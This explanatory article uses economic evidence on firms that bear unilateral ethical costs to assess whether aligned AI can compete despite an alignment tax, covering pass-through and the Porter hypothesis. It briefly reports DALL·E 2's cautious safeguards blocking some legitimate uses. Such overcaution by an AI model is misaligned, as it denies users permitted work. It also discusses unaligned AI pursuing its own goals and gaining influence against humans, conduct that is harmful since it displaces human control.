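# Firms that bear ethical or regulatory costs their rivals escape, as evidence about alignment taxes

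## What an alignment tax is and why firms are used as evidence

An alignment tax is the extra money, time or computing power that an aligned AI system requires compared with an unaligned one, or the performance it loses. The word "tax" is figurative. An aligned system reliably tries to do what its users want, whereas an unaligned one pursues some other goal, perhaps one it picked up by accident in training.

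The size of the tax matters because AI developers compete with one another, and because aligned systems may have to compete with unaligned ones for money and influence. Competition between aligned and unaligned systems has no long track record, so people who argue about it use evidence from markets, where some firms have paid for clean production, safe factories or a social mission while their rivals did not. Whether such firms do fine or lose out to their rivals may indicate how aligned AI would fare.

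### The tax and its limits

The term "alignment tax" comes from a talk that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave at a conference in San Francisco in 2019. He meant the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and an AI that is merely competent. Wiktionary's entry for the term quotes his description of it as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders.

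Yudkowsky's *Aligning adds time* (2017) measures the alignment tax in time. It compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One cuts every possible corner and ends up with an unaligned superintelligence. The other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. Yudkowsky proposes that the careful project will take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. If the reckless project needed one year, the careful one would need at least eighteen months, and if it needed ten years, the careful one would need at least twelve.

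Yudkowsky supports this mostly with examples from engineering. NASA wrote almost bug-free code for some projects, at 100 times the cost per line, and most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. These examples are evidence about the size of the tax, but not about whether anyone can bear it and stay in business, because NASA doesn't lose customers to rivals that spend less on reliability.

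At one extreme the tax is zero. Alignment then costs no performance and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry in an online forum's glossary, sets against this a worst case called "Max Tax", in which alignment destroys all of the system's performance. *What is an alignment tax* spells out what that would mean: the aligned system would take forever to develop, need infinite computing power or be completely useless, and people would have to choose between unaligned AI and no AI. Both entries expect the truth to lie somewhere in between. (Zero isn't strictly the floor, because alignment training sometimes raises a model's test scores.)

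Machine-learning researchers now use the term more narrowly. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) the tax is a difference between two scores,

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the model before safety training and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the same model afterwards. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) adds a condition that is easy to overlook: the loss of capability only means something at a fixed level of safety. A developer that reports a tiny tax may have found a cheap method, or may have bought very little alignment. The same ambiguity hangs over a factory that spends almost nothing on fire safety.

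*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which Jan Leike wrote around the time ChatGPT appeared, when he was an alignment researcher at OpenAI, gives the most useful breakdown for a comparison with firms. It separates lost performance, the cost of development and the delay before release. Lost performance can also be converted into money. If an aligned model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match its unaligned counterpart, it uses twice the computing power, and the tax is 100%. Measured this way, the tax looks like an ordinary production cost, such as the cost of running a cleaner factory.

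### Paying the tax or reducing it

Christiano saw two ways of dealing with the alignment tax. One is to get developers to accept it. According to an EA Forum entry on the term, that could mean persuading them individually or helping a group of them coordinate so that they all accept it. The other is to reduce the tax, either by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or by finding ways to align the algorithms developers already use.

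Much current research aims to reduce the alignment tax. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which describes a way to improve a model's behaviour by adding synthetic text to its training data, explains that this matters in practice because developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple to implement and reduces capability only slightly. *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* is optimistic about the market as a whole. It points out that the leading developers all train their models on human or AI feedback, an imperfect alignment technique, because they need it to compete. It expects early investment to make other techniques cheaper, as it did with solar power.

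The cost of solar power shrank, though, so it is little evidence of how firms fare while a cost remains. The record of ethical firms is evidence about the other response, which is to pay the tax. It is most directly relevant to a developer who pays alone and so bears a unilateral cost, meaning one that rivals escape. Coordination would turn the tax into a common cost, which every competitor bears.

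### Why aligned AI needs a low tax

A second idea of Christiano's, also from 2019, explains why competitiveness matters. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. One might hope that humans would decide what happens with about 99% of the future. The argument relies on symmetry. We can think of the humans as 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group can gain influence as effectively as the AI can, each should end up with as much influence as the AI, so together they should keep their 99%.

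That argument depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that people with aligned AI can gain influence as effectively as an unaligned AI with equal resources. Whatever the unaligned AI does to get ahead, such as investing or building better machines, a human group of the same size can do something equivalent. The influence has to be flexible, meaning that people can decide later how to use it, because they do not yet know what they want in the long run. Christiano did not think the assumption strictly true, and he listed eleven ways it could fail, starting with a failure to solve alignment at all. He still thought it a good enough approximation to reason from.

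An alignment tax breaks the symmetry, and how much this matters depends on whether the tax is a one-time loss or a continuing one. If the 99 groups lose a tenth of their resources once, they still hold 98.9% of what is left, so the loss hardly matters. But if the tax slows their growth, so that the unaligned AI doubles its resources every year while the human groups add only 90%, their 99-to-1 lead disappears in about 90 years and their share keeps shrinking after that. (These growth rates are invented. Slower growth all round would slow the decline but not prevent it.) A firm faces a version of this if its standard reduces the profits that would have paid for its next factory.

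### Two kinds of tax

Solving the technical problem of alignment would not necessarily remove the disadvantage. Joe Carlsmith's *Can goodness compete?* (2025) separates two costs that the phrase "alignment tax" covers. The directing cost comes from pointing an AI at a goal. It may be hard to get a system to pursue what its makers intend, and harder if the goal is difficult to measure, like human welfare, than if it is clicks. Technical alignment research tries to lower this cost. The content cost comes from what the values themselves forbid or demand, so it may remain even if that research succeeds completely. An AI with good values may still refuse to lie, cheat or steal, and a rival that does all three may have an advantage.

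An ethical firm mostly pays a content cost. Take a tannery that treats its waste water while the other tanneries on the river dump theirs. The owner knows how to treat the water and can tell the staff to do it, so the expense comes from refusing a more profitable option. Firms do have some directing costs, such as when a clothing brand pays inspectors to check whether its suppliers follow its rules, but these are small compared with the cost of specifying a goal for a mind more capable than its makers. The record of such firms could therefore show that scruples are affordable without showing that alignment is affordable. The record is more valuable in one respect because it mostly concerns the content cost, which Carlsmith expects to remain after the engineering work is done.

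Carlsmith also distinguishes between two kinds of contest. In some, such as arms races, all the parties would prefer a different outcome and can reach it by coordinating. In others, one party has an advantage because of its values. Carlsmith's example is a "locust-like" agent that wants only to consume resources as fast as possible, and so has no reason to accept a deal to slow down. Competition between tanneries is more like an arms race, because nobody runs a tannery in order to pollute, and an owner who dumps waste to save money might welcome a rule that made everybody stop. Firms are therefore evidence about rivals that are indifferent to the standard, but not much evidence about rivals that want to break it.

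### Surviving, holding one's share and keeping the standard

"Ethical firms can compete" could mean that they survive, that they keep their market share, or that they maintain their ethical standards. A firm can easily do some of these without the others. In ten years, the tannery might still be open and treating its water, but only as a small workshop supplying one maker of expensive gloves, while polluters produce nearly all the region's leather. Or it might keep its share of the region's leather sales by secretly switching off its treatment plant at night.

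The small workshop may be a good result for its owner, but it is a defeat for strategy-stealing, which requires the 99 groups to keep roughly their share of influence and the AI systems acting for them to stay aligned. If a system stops pursuing what people want, the influence it holds is no longer theirs. A list of ethical firms still in business is therefore weak evidence for the hopeful view unless it also shows their market share and whether they still do what made them ethical.

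### The hopeful argument and its mirror image

With those distinctions in place, the case for optimism from firms looks like this:

1. Firms that bear unilateral costs often survive.
2. They survive real competition, and something like a patent or a loyal clientele does not merely shield them from it.
3. The alignment tax is comparable to their costs in size and kind.
4. Competition between aligned and unaligned AI resembles market competition in the respects that matter.

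The conclusion is that aligned AI can pay its tax and still compete.

Premise 1 is the easiest to support but contributes least to the argument, because it concerns only survival. The argument needs a stronger version in which the firms also hold their market share and keep their standard. Premise 2 is needed because many firms can afford ethical standards for unrelated reasons. A company with a famous brand and a high profit margin (profit as a share of revenue) can spend a few percent of revenue on better conditions with little effect on its business. That would reassure an AI developer in the same position, but not one whose customers can quickly switch to a cheaper model.

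Premise 3 makes a claim about size, which is a question of measurement, and a claim about kind, for which the difference between directing costs and content costs already poses a problem. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an economic model of the race to build human-level AI, gives one reason to doubt premise 4. In ordinary research and development, a firm that skips safety tests risks a failed investment and a damaged reputation. In the modeled race, the tests help determine whether the product has any value or ruins everyone, including the firm's rivals.

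The pessimistic argument uses the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. Its best-known version appears in *Meditations On Moloch* (Alexander, 2014), an essay on how competition can force people to give up things they all value. One of its examples is a garment maker in a highly competitive industry who would like to pay workers more. Higher wages would force the firm to raise prices, and it would lose its customers to cheaper rivals and go bankrupt. Many of the rivals may feel the same way, but none can raise wages without a guarantee that the others will too. Once one competitor gains by sacrificing the shared value, the rest must do the same or be replaced by firms that will. Applied to alignment, the argument implies that developers who insist on it will either be driven out of the market or learn to stop insisting.

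Leike reaches much the same conclusion without the philosophy. He argues that companies can't bear a significant tax in a highly competitive market with no universal standard to enforce alignment. Even 10% might be prohibitive, because customers can easily switch to a cheaper model. His example is DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator whose cautious safeguards blocked some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and saw wider adoption. Leike concedes that this is only a correlation, since the products also differed in other ways. The tax in this example was a restriction on the content people could make.

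Both arguments depend on premises 3 and 4, so someone who thinks AI is too unlike the garment trade can't accept the pessimist's sweatshop and reject the optimist's surviving firms. The economic record can settle the dispute over the first two premises, where each side makes an assumption that may fail in a given market. Alexander's garment maker earns almost nothing on each sale and has buyers who look only at the price. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, argues that niceness can win if people are assumed to be 95% selfish instead of 100%.

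*Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes keeping expensive precautions for the few actions that could end in catastrophe, whereas the pessimist also tends to assume that the tax falls evenly on everything an AI does. If one action in a thousand costs 100 times as much as usual, the total cost rises by only about 10%, though Leike thought that even 10% might already be too much.

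## When a higher cost drives a firm out of a market

In Alexander's hypothetical example, a garment maker raises wages and goes bankrupt, but some real firms stay in business while paying for a standard that their rivals ignore. Whether a firm survives depends on the price it can charge and the costs it has to cover.

Suppose a firm sells its product at a price $p$. Each additional unit costs it $c$, mostly for materials and labor. It also has costs that don't depend on how much it makes, such as rent and machinery, and each unit's share of these is $f$. (Here $f$ includes the return that investors require before they will keep their money in the firm.) Now let the firm adopt a standard that adds $t$ to the cost of each unit. It can stay in business only if

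$$p - c - t \geq f.$$

A firm that fails this test may still trade for years. It can't get back the money it has already spent on machinery, so it does better to keep running as long as the price covers $c + t$. It closes when the machines wear out and nobody will pay for new ones. A count of ethical firms still in business can therefore include some that will close when their machines need replacing.

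### Identical goods and free entry

The test is hardest to pass in a market where every firm sells the same thing at the same cost and anyone can set up a new firm. If the price is above $c + f$, newcomers arrive and their output pushes it down. If the price is below $c + f$, firms leave and it rises. It settles at $p = c + f$, and a firm that pays $t$ alone is left with

$$p - c - t = f - t < f.$$

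Under perfect competition, any extra cost $t$ above zero eventually drives the firm out of the market, though a small cost may take longer than a large one. The firm can't raise its price to cover the cost, because its buyers can get the same product from a rival. Economists call the share of a cost increase that a firm recovers through a higher price its pass-through. RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review for the British competition authority, explains that in such a market a firm's pass-through of a cost that only it bears is zero.

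If every firm has to pay $t$, the price rises to cover it. At the old price no firm earns enough to replace worn-out machines, so the industry shrinks until the price reaches $c + t + f$. Then $p - c - t = f$, and the remaining firms can afford to replace their machines again. Buyers purchase somewhat less at the higher price, so the industry ends up smaller, but paying $t$ puts no firm at a disadvantage to its rivals. Dechezleprêtre and Sato make the same point about pollution rules in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017), where they note that two competitors facing identical regulation have no competitiveness problem.

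Full pass-through depends on unit costs staying flat as output changes. If unit costs fall when the industry cuts output, the price rises by less than $t$. A firm that pays more than its rivals to follow the rule bears the difference alone.

### A firm with an 8 percent margin

A hypothetical firm sells 100 units at \$100 each and makes \$8 profit on each. It adopts a standard that costs \$2 a unit, or 2 percent of revenue, and its rivals do not. Its demand elasticity is 4, so it loses about 4 percent of its sales for each 1 percent it raises its price while rivals keep theirs fixed.

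We can work out the firm's other costs from the elasticity. If a firm sets its price to maximize profit, the gap between $p$ and $c$, as a share of $p$, equals one divided by the elasticity. Ashenfelter, Ashmore and colleagues (1998) derive this standard rule in *Identifying the Firm-Specific Cost Pass-Through Rate*, which studies office supplies. One divided by four is 25 percent, so $c$ is \$75. Of the remaining \$25, \$8 is profit and \$17 covers overheads, so overheads total \$1,700.

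Suppose, for illustration, that the firm's investors insist on \$500 of the \$800 profit. Then $f$ is \$22, and the firm has \$3 a unit of rent, which is profit above what it needs to stay in business. So a firm with an 8 percent margin may not be able to give up the full 8 percent and survive. If the investors needed all \$800, even a small unilateral cost would eventually close the firm.

| What happens | Price | Units sold | Profit |
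| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the standard | \$100 | 100 | \$800 |
| The firm absorbs the cost | \$100 | 100 | \$600 |
| The firm passes on half | \$101 | 96 | \$604 |
| The firm passes on all of it | \$102 | 92 | \$600 |
| Every firm pays and passes on all of it | \$102 | 99 | \$775 |
| Identical good, the firm charges \$102 | \$102 | 0 | −\$1,700 |
| Identical good, the firm matches a rival at \$97 | \$97 | 100 | \$300 |

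Absorbing the cost and passing it on turn out to be equally profitable. If the firm passes the cost on, it still makes \$8 on each of 92 units, or \$736, but the same overheads are spread over fewer units, which cancels the benefit of keeping its margin. Profit falls by about a quarter either way, but passing the cost on also loses the firm customers. Most of them go to rivals, and *Using the Economics of the Pass-Through in Proving Antitrust Injury* treats this diversion of sales as the normal result when one firm pays more than its competitors.

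The firm survives either way, since \$600 is more than \$500. It keeps its market share only if it absorbs the cost, which leaves it a quarter less profit to invest in growth. Whether its owners remain willing to pay is a separate matter. If every firm in the market pays, buyers have no cheaper rival to switch to. The table uses an assumed 1 percent drop in total purchases for this case, which reduces the firm's profit by only \$25.

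Suppose the product is identical to a rival's, and the rival has idle machines. If the firm charges \$102, it sells nothing and still owes its overheads. If it charges \$100, the rival gains by undercutting it, because the rival can make extra units for \$75. Competition pushes the price toward \$97, the lowest at which a firm of this size without the standard can satisfy its investors. At that price the constrained firm loses the rent that had been paying for the standard. It makes \$300, which is too little, so it closes when its machines wear out.

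### How much of a cost reaches the price

Most markets are somewhere between perfect competition and monopoly. For a common cost, with flat unit costs, RBB Economics give the pass-through as

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 + \theta(1 + E)},$$

where $\theta$ runs from 0 under perfect competition to 1 under monopoly, and $E$ measures how the demand curve bends (it is zero for a straight line). Perfect competition gives full pass-through, and a monopolist facing straight-line demand passes on half.

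If $n$ similar firms sell identical goods and compete by choosing how much to produce, $\theta$ is $1/n$, and a cost that only one firm bears raises the market price by $\rho/n$ for each dollar. With ten firms and linear demand, a \$2 cost borne by all of them raises the price by about \$1.82, while the same cost borne by one firm raises it by about 18 cents. As the number of competitors grows, firms can recover more of a shared cost through the price, but a firm that bears a cost alone can recover less of it.

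Ashenfelter and his colleagues measured this gap at Staples, an American office-supply chain that wanted to merge with its rival Office Depot. They matched 30 products that both chains sold in 1995 and 1996, and used Office Depot's costs to separate industry-wide changes from those that affected Staples alone. Staples changed its prices by about 8.5 percent when costs changed by 10 percent across the industry, but by only about 1.5 percent when its own costs alone changed by that much. Leaving out Office Depot's costs gave an estimate of 5.7 percent, so a study that omits rivals' costs can overstate how much a firm would recover if only its own costs rose.

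The merging companies objected that 17 of the 30 products were pens, which made up 2.3 percent of Staples' sales, but a second sample assembled by their own expert gave nearly identical rates. The exact rates still come from one retailer, and RBB Economics found no clear evidence on how large the gap usually is. Muehlegger and Sweeney (2022), in *Pass-Through of Own and Rival Cost Shocks*, draw the same distinction for American oil refineries during the fracking boom and stress that a firm's price depends on its competitors' costs as well as its own.

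### Why firms with higher costs survive

Many firms have higher costs than their rivals for reasons unrelated to ethics, and many of them stay in business. Syverson (2004) notes that makers of specialty products often have higher unit costs than mass producers but can thrive if certain buyers like what they make. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson studied industries where they could observe each producer's prices and quantities separately. They found that technical efficiency and demand each affect survival, and that earlier work had understated both effects. An ethical firm with a popular product may therefore outlast a rival with lower costs, though serving a niche also limits its market share.

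If firms differ in productivity and each has some power over its price, a unilateral cost won't push all of them out of the market. Cherniwchan, Copeland and Taylor (2013) model such an industry in *Environmental Regulations and International Competitiveness*. In their model, a rule that foreign rivals escape reduces the home firms' profits and market share, and the least productive of them stop exporting or close. The damage is greater if buyers can easily substitute one firm's product for another's.

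Distance also protects firms. If two concrete plants 100 miles apart charge the same price, plus 10 cents a unit for every mile of delivery, each serves the half of the road nearer to it. If one plant then raises its price by \$2 a unit, the boundary moves ten miles toward it and it loses a fifth of its territory. It keeps the customers close by, who would have to pay about \$10 a unit for delivery from the other plant. In *Market Structure and Productivity* (2004), Syverson tested this kind of reasoning on American ready-mixed concrete. Where plants were close together, the least productive ones were more productive than the least productive plants elsewhere, which fits the idea that weak plants can't survive near strong rivals.

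*Why Is Productivity Correlated with Competition?* (Backus, 2020) re-examined the concrete industry and found no evidence that competition raises productivity by removing inefficient plants. Competition may instead force managers to run their plants better. If so, a firm under pressure could find savings it had overlooked rather than raise its price or close.

The cost of switching suppliers protects a firm as distance does, but only among the customers it already has. If a tenth of them leave every year for unrelated reasons and all new buyers choose a cheaper rival, the firm will have about 35 percent of its original customers after ten years. Captive customers also complicate the effect of costs that all firms share. Garrod, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Cost Pass-Through when Prices are Dispersed*, show that when some buyers are tied to one seller and others shop around,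 the price rise each group faces depends on the shape of demand.

A firm can even recover its whole cost if its rivals can't serve everyone. Suppose buyers want 1,000 units and the firms without the standard can make only 800. The price has to rise until firms with the standard will make the other 200, so it covers $t$, and the cheaper firms keep the difference as extra profit. This lasts until the cheaper firms build more plants, which the extra profit helps them do.

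Barriers to building new plants make the protection last longer, and sometimes the rule itself creates the barrier. Dechezleprêtre and Sato cite a study of the American cement industry, which found that air-pollution amendments passed in 1990 left running costs unchanged but added \$5 million to \$10 million to the cost of a new plant. They also describe a study which found that plants in counties with strict air rules were less likely to close than plants elsewhere but grew more slowly. One possible reason is that the rules kept newcomers out. A researcher who counted only closures would have thought the strict counties had the advantage.

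A patent or a famous brand gives a firm rent to spend on its standard. As long as $t$ is smaller than the rent, the firm can absorb the cost and keep its market share, unless rivals have similar rents and use them to cut prices or expand. *Cost-Price Relationships in a Concentrated Economy*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, finds that when costs rise, profit margins fall less in more concentrated industries, and that a rise in concentration like the one between 2005 and 2019 increases pass-through by 27 percent. The formula above predicts the opposite for ordinary demand curves, so concentration may shelter firms more than the textbook suggests. Firms with such rents support the hopeful argument's premise about survival, but not its premise about real competition.

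Finally, some standards cost the same however much a firm sells. If the \$2 in the example were really a \$200 annual bill, a firm selling 10,000 units would pay 2 cents a unit. The bill doesn't change the cost of making one more unit, so the firm has no reason to raise its price in the short run and can keep its customers, though it loses profit. A fixed cost may still drive out small firms while barely affecting large ones, even if every firm faces the same bill. Of the alignment taxes that Leike distinguished, the cost of development is largely fixed, whereas extra computing power for each answer is a cost per unit.

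### Costs that partly pay for themselves

The $t$ in the survival condition should be the net cost. A standard may attract buyers who pay $b$ more per unit, or workers whose lower wages save $w$ per unit, and it may prompt changes in production that save $s$. What the firm has to cover is

$$t_{\text{net}} = t - b - w - s.$$

If buyers in the example paid an extra \$1 a unit and lower wages saved 50 cents, the standard would cost the firm 50 cents a unit instead of \$2. Mission-driven firms, whose owners or charters put a social aim beside or above profit, are the best place to check whether buyers do pay more and workers do accept less.

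The Porter hypothesis concerns the savings term $s$. In 1991 Michael Porter, a Harvard economist, wrote that strict environmental regulations don't inevitably hurt a firm's position against its rivals and that "they often enhance it". He and Claas van der Linde argued from case studies that pollution is often wasted material, so a firm required to pollute less may discover a cheaper way to produce.

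*The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) separates three claims that people often confuse. The weak version is that well-designed regulation spurs innovation. The strong version is that this innovation often more than offsets the cost of complying, which would make $t_{\text{net}}$ negative. The narrow version is that flexible rules, such as a tax on emissions, give firms more reason to innovate than rules that prescribe a technology.

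Critics asked why a firm would need a law to make it do something profitable. One answer is that managers don't always maximize profit. They put off investments that cost money now and pay off later, or exaggerate the cost of new technology to their bosses. Another answer is that a firm may hold back because rivals will copy whatever it develops, so every firm waits for another to go first. A rule that binds the whole industry ends the waiting. But the benefit then depends on every firm bearing the cost, and rivals can still copy a firm that acts alone.

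The evidence for the weak version is good. Ambec and colleagues cite a study of American industries in which a 1 percent rise in pollution-control costs was associated with a 0.15 percent rise in research spending, although the number of patents didn't clearly change. Dechezleprêtre and Sato report that Europe's carbon market raised low-carbon innovation among the companies it covers by 30 percent relative to a comparison group. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (2024) pooled 58 papers and found that regulation had a positive effect on green innovation and that the evidence also supported the narrow version.

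Innovation isn't the same as profit, however. Lah and Kotnik (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Porter Hypothesis*, examined 84 highly cited papers and found more tests of the weak version, which concerns innovation, than of the strong version, which concerns profit and is the harder question.

The strong version has less support. *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation and international competitiveness* (2024) highlights a study by Paul Lanoie and colleagues that considered how regulation affects business performance both by raising costs and by prompting innovation. Regulation increased research spending, but its net effect on performance was negative. Dechezleprêtre and Sato reach the same conclusion from a broader review: innovation makes regulation cheaper than it first looks, but doesn't usually make it profitable. This may be partly because green research displaces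 other research. For example, American paper mills under stricter rules invested more in pollution control and less in other improvements to productivity.

There are exceptions, such as the oil refineries around Los Angeles, which became less productive when air rules tightened but within a few years were more productive than refineries elsewhere in the country. One explanation, which Ambec and colleagues mention, is that the returns to research are very uneven, so a few innovations save a great deal even if the average one doesn't cover its cost. That would also explain how Porter could find persuasive case studies for a claim that isn't true of most firms.

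For the firm in the example, then, it is reasonable to expect innovation to reduce the \$2 somewhat but not eliminate it. A saving narrows the gap with rivals only if they can't copy it. Dechezleprêtre and Sato note that knowledge from regulated firms may spread to unregulated ones, which is good for the world but doesn't restore the regulated firms' position. If a tannery that treats its waste water discovers a process that saves \$1 a hide, and the polluting tannery next door copies it, both have lower costs and the clean tannery is as far behind as before.

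## Whether competition weakens a firm's willingness to pay for its standards

The survival condition assumes the standard is fixed, but an owner under pressure can also keep a firm open by lowering the standard. A tannery that can't afford to treat all its waste water might treat half of it. That would keep the tannery open, but its survival would no longer support the hopeful argument. Economists disagree about whether competition pushes owners to lower their standards.

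### Ethics as something owners buy

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argues that competition can spread practices often blamed on greed, such as child labor and bribery, even among owners who dislike them. He assumes that ethical conduct is a normal good, meaning that people buy more of it as their incomes rise. An owner who refuses to hire children gives up profit. If rivals do hire children, their costs fall and competition lowers the market price. This reduces the owner's income, which makes the owner less willing to give up profit for ethical conduct.

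Suppose a shoemaker could earn \$50,000 a year by hiring children or \$46,000 by hiring only adults, and is willing to give up as much as a tenth of the higher figure to avoid child labor. The shoemaker hires adults. Then rivals start hiring children, the price of shoes falls, and the shoemaker can now earn \$30,000 with children or \$26,000 with adults. Hiring adults still costs \$4,000, but a tenth of \$30,000 is only \$3,000, so the shoemaker hires children too. The shoemaker's opinion of child labor hasn't changed, and the business could have survived without child labor. Under perfect competition, the shoemaker would have to copy the rivals or close.

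The argument applies to misconduct that lowers a firm's costs, and Shleifer distinguishes bribes that do this from bribes that raise costs. An importer who bribes a customs officer to waive a tariff can undercut honest importers, which pressures them to do the same. But if the officer demands a bribe for a permit the importer is already entitled to, the bribe raises the importer's costs and gives the importer a reason to report it.

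Shleifer thinks that moral persuasion works mainly on firms with rents, meaning profits above the competitive level. Protesters can discourage Nike from using child labor because its brand earns it such profits, and the wealthiest universities can afford to turn down commercial work that would distract them from teaching. A subcontractor with no rents may find the protesters just as convincing but can't afford to change. He doesn't expect customers to solve the problem either, because "in the short run people want cheaper shoes". If he is right, campaigns for better conduct will visibly succeed mostly among famous brands, whose survival is the weakest evidence about how firms fare under real competition.

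He is nevertheless optimistic about the long run, because competition drives innovation and growth, and richer societies are willing to pay more for ethical behavior, both as customers and through governments that enforce the law. Growth may also change what people consider ethical by replacing tribal loyalties with more universal ones. But this could take decades, so it offers little help to a firm whose rivals are undercutting it now.

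The assumption about income has some experimental support. In *The Causal Effect of Income Growth on Consumer Social Responsibility*, Bartling, Valero and Weber (2020) designed laboratory markets in which buyers could pay extra for products that did less harm to other people. When they raised buyers' incomes, the less harmful products' share of purchases rose. Shleifer's short-run argument depends on owners responding the same way, but the experiment didn't vary owners' incomes.

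### Why the effects of competition might cancel

Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, conclude instead that, under certain conditions, the intensity of competition has no influence on a firm's standard. In their model, a firm chooses a price and a standard, and its owner cares about profit and about the harm the firm does. If customers dislike the standard, competition has two opposing effects. The firm loses more customers because they can switch easily, but it loses less money with each one because competition has already reduced its profit per sale. Under the model's conditions, these effects cancel exactly.

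Suppose a company sells 1,000 bottles of vitamins and is deciding whether to stop exaggerating their benefits. If it stops, buyers will value each bottle 10 cents less, which affects sales the same way a 10-cent price rise would.

| | Mild competition | Fierce competition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bottles sold | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Profit per bottle, before overheads | \$20 | \$2 |
| Sales lost by being honest | 5 | 50 |
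| Profit lost by being honest | \$100 | \$100 |

The profit per bottle is what a profit-maximizing firm would earn, given how readily its customers leave. Honesty costs \$100 in both markets, or 10 cents a bottle. The company could instead lower its price by 10 cents, which would keep every customer and cost the same \$100. In either market, the owner will choose honesty if they value it at more than 10 cents a bottle, but not if they value it at less. The same is true of a standard that adds 10 cents to the cost of making each bottle.

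In general, the firm chooses the standard $a$ at which

$$\alpha W'(a) = c'(a) + \phi'(a).$$

Here $W'(a)$ is the harm per unit that a slightly stricter standard would prevent, and $\alpha$ is the weight the owner gives to harm relative to profit. On the other side, $c'(a)$ is the extra production cost per unit and $\phi'(a)$ is the value each customer loses, which is negative if customers like the standard. The equation does not depend on how many rivals the firm has or how quickly its customers would leave.

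The result requires three conditions. Owners must care about harm in proportion to their sales, so that selling two bottles with a misleading label is twice as bad to them as selling one. The cost of the standard must also grow in proportion to sales, as it does for a purer ingredient but not for a testing laboratory. And the firm must be free to change its price.

The model also assumes that an owner values an extra dollar equally whether the firm is rich or poor, which is where it really differs from Shleifer's. The \$100 is 0.5 percent of the \$20,000 that the vitamin company earns before overheads under mild competition, but 5 percent of the \$2,000 it earns under fierce competition. An owner in Shleifer's model would mind losing the \$100 more under fierce competition. Dewatripont and Tirole's assumption seems more plausible for a listed company whose shareholders each own a little of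 many firms, and Shleifer's for a workshop that provides its owner's whole income.

### Where competition does change the standard

Competition matters again if one of the three conditions fails. Suppose a regulator fixes the price of vitamins, so that the company still earns \$20 a bottle when competition becomes fierce. Honesty now costs it \$1,000 (50 sales at \$20 each) instead of \$100, and it can't lower its price to win those customers back, so it has a much stronger reason to exaggerate. If customers preferred the honest company, a fixed price would instead give it a stronger reason to be honest, because raising its standard would be the only way to attract more of them.

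Some owners object to an act equally at any scale. An owner who would pay \$80 to avoid lying at all will still lie if honesty costs \$100. If new rivals take half the company's customers, honesty costs only \$50, so the owner will pay for it. Competition that increased the company's sales would instead raise the cost of honesty and make lying more likely.

*Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis 2023) models financial firms facing a kind of misconduct that provokes an immediate emotional reaction in those who commit it. This discomfort does not grow with the profit from the misconduct. Where many small firms compete, none can earn enough from the misconduct to outweigh the discomfort, so they all stay honest. A market with only a few firms may settle into either honesty or widespread misconduct.

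People reason more coolly about other misconduct, and Thanassoulis finds that the effect of competition on it depends on how firms respond to new rivals. Firms in a mass market cut their prices, while those in a niche market raise them and concentrate on the customers who like their product most. He assumes that the penalty for misconduct depends on a firm's profits, so a firm with thin margins has less to lose if regulators catch it. More competition therefore increases this kind of misconduct in mass markets and reduces it in niche markets. Scandals have come from both crowded and concentrated markets. Britain had 6,619 active firms in the market where sellers pushed unsuitable payment insurance on borrowers, whereas only 7 to 18 banks set LIBOR, the benchmark interest rate at the center of another scandal.

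The most important exception to the hopeful argument is firms that are much more ethical than their rivals. A very scrupulous vitamin maker might want to sell at a loss to keep customers away from a dishonest competitor. It can't do that for long, so its price is no longer flexible. Nonprofits are in the same position because they have no profit margin to cut. Dewatripont and Tirole show that if customers benefit from misconduct, or think they do, intense competition forces both kinds of firm toward the standard of the least ethical for-profit firm. One for-profit rival entering an all-nonprofit market is enough to start this.

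Standards that customers, workers or investors will pay for survive competition. Competition removes the owner's willingness to pay for standards out of conscience, and an ethical firm needs that willingness when nobody else will cover the cost.

Dewatripont and Tirole cite research on American hospitals that fits the exception. Nonprofit hospitals that faced more competition from for-profit ones gave more weight to financial results in deciding managers' pay and replacement, and donors responded by giving less. The two economists would protect nonprofits from such rivals rather than weaken competition in general, because they think the owners' motives matter more than the number of firms. They cite a nursing home study that found private-equity ownership raised short-term mortality among Medicare patients by 10 percent.

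### Experiments on competition and morality

The best support for the irrelevance result comes from laboratory markets. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling and Weber (2013) recruited students in Zurich to act as sellers, buyers and bystanders, and paid them according to the outcome. In each round a seller offered one of two products, both worth 50 points to a buyer. The harmful product cost nothing to make but took 60 points from a bystander, while the harmless one cost 10 points to make. Sellers set their own prices, and each market ran for 24 rounds. If everybody had been selfish, only the harmful product would have sold.

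In the basic version, with six sellers and five buyers, the harmless product made up 44 percent of sales, and its share stayed roughly stable. By the last six rounds it cost buyers about 5 points more than the harmful one, so buyers and sellers were splitting the 10-point cost about equally. The experimenters then ran markets with eight sellers. Prices fell, but the harmless product's share was 54 percent. The difference from 44 percent wasn't statistically significant, so the safe conclusion is that extra competition didn't visibly reduce the harmless product's share.

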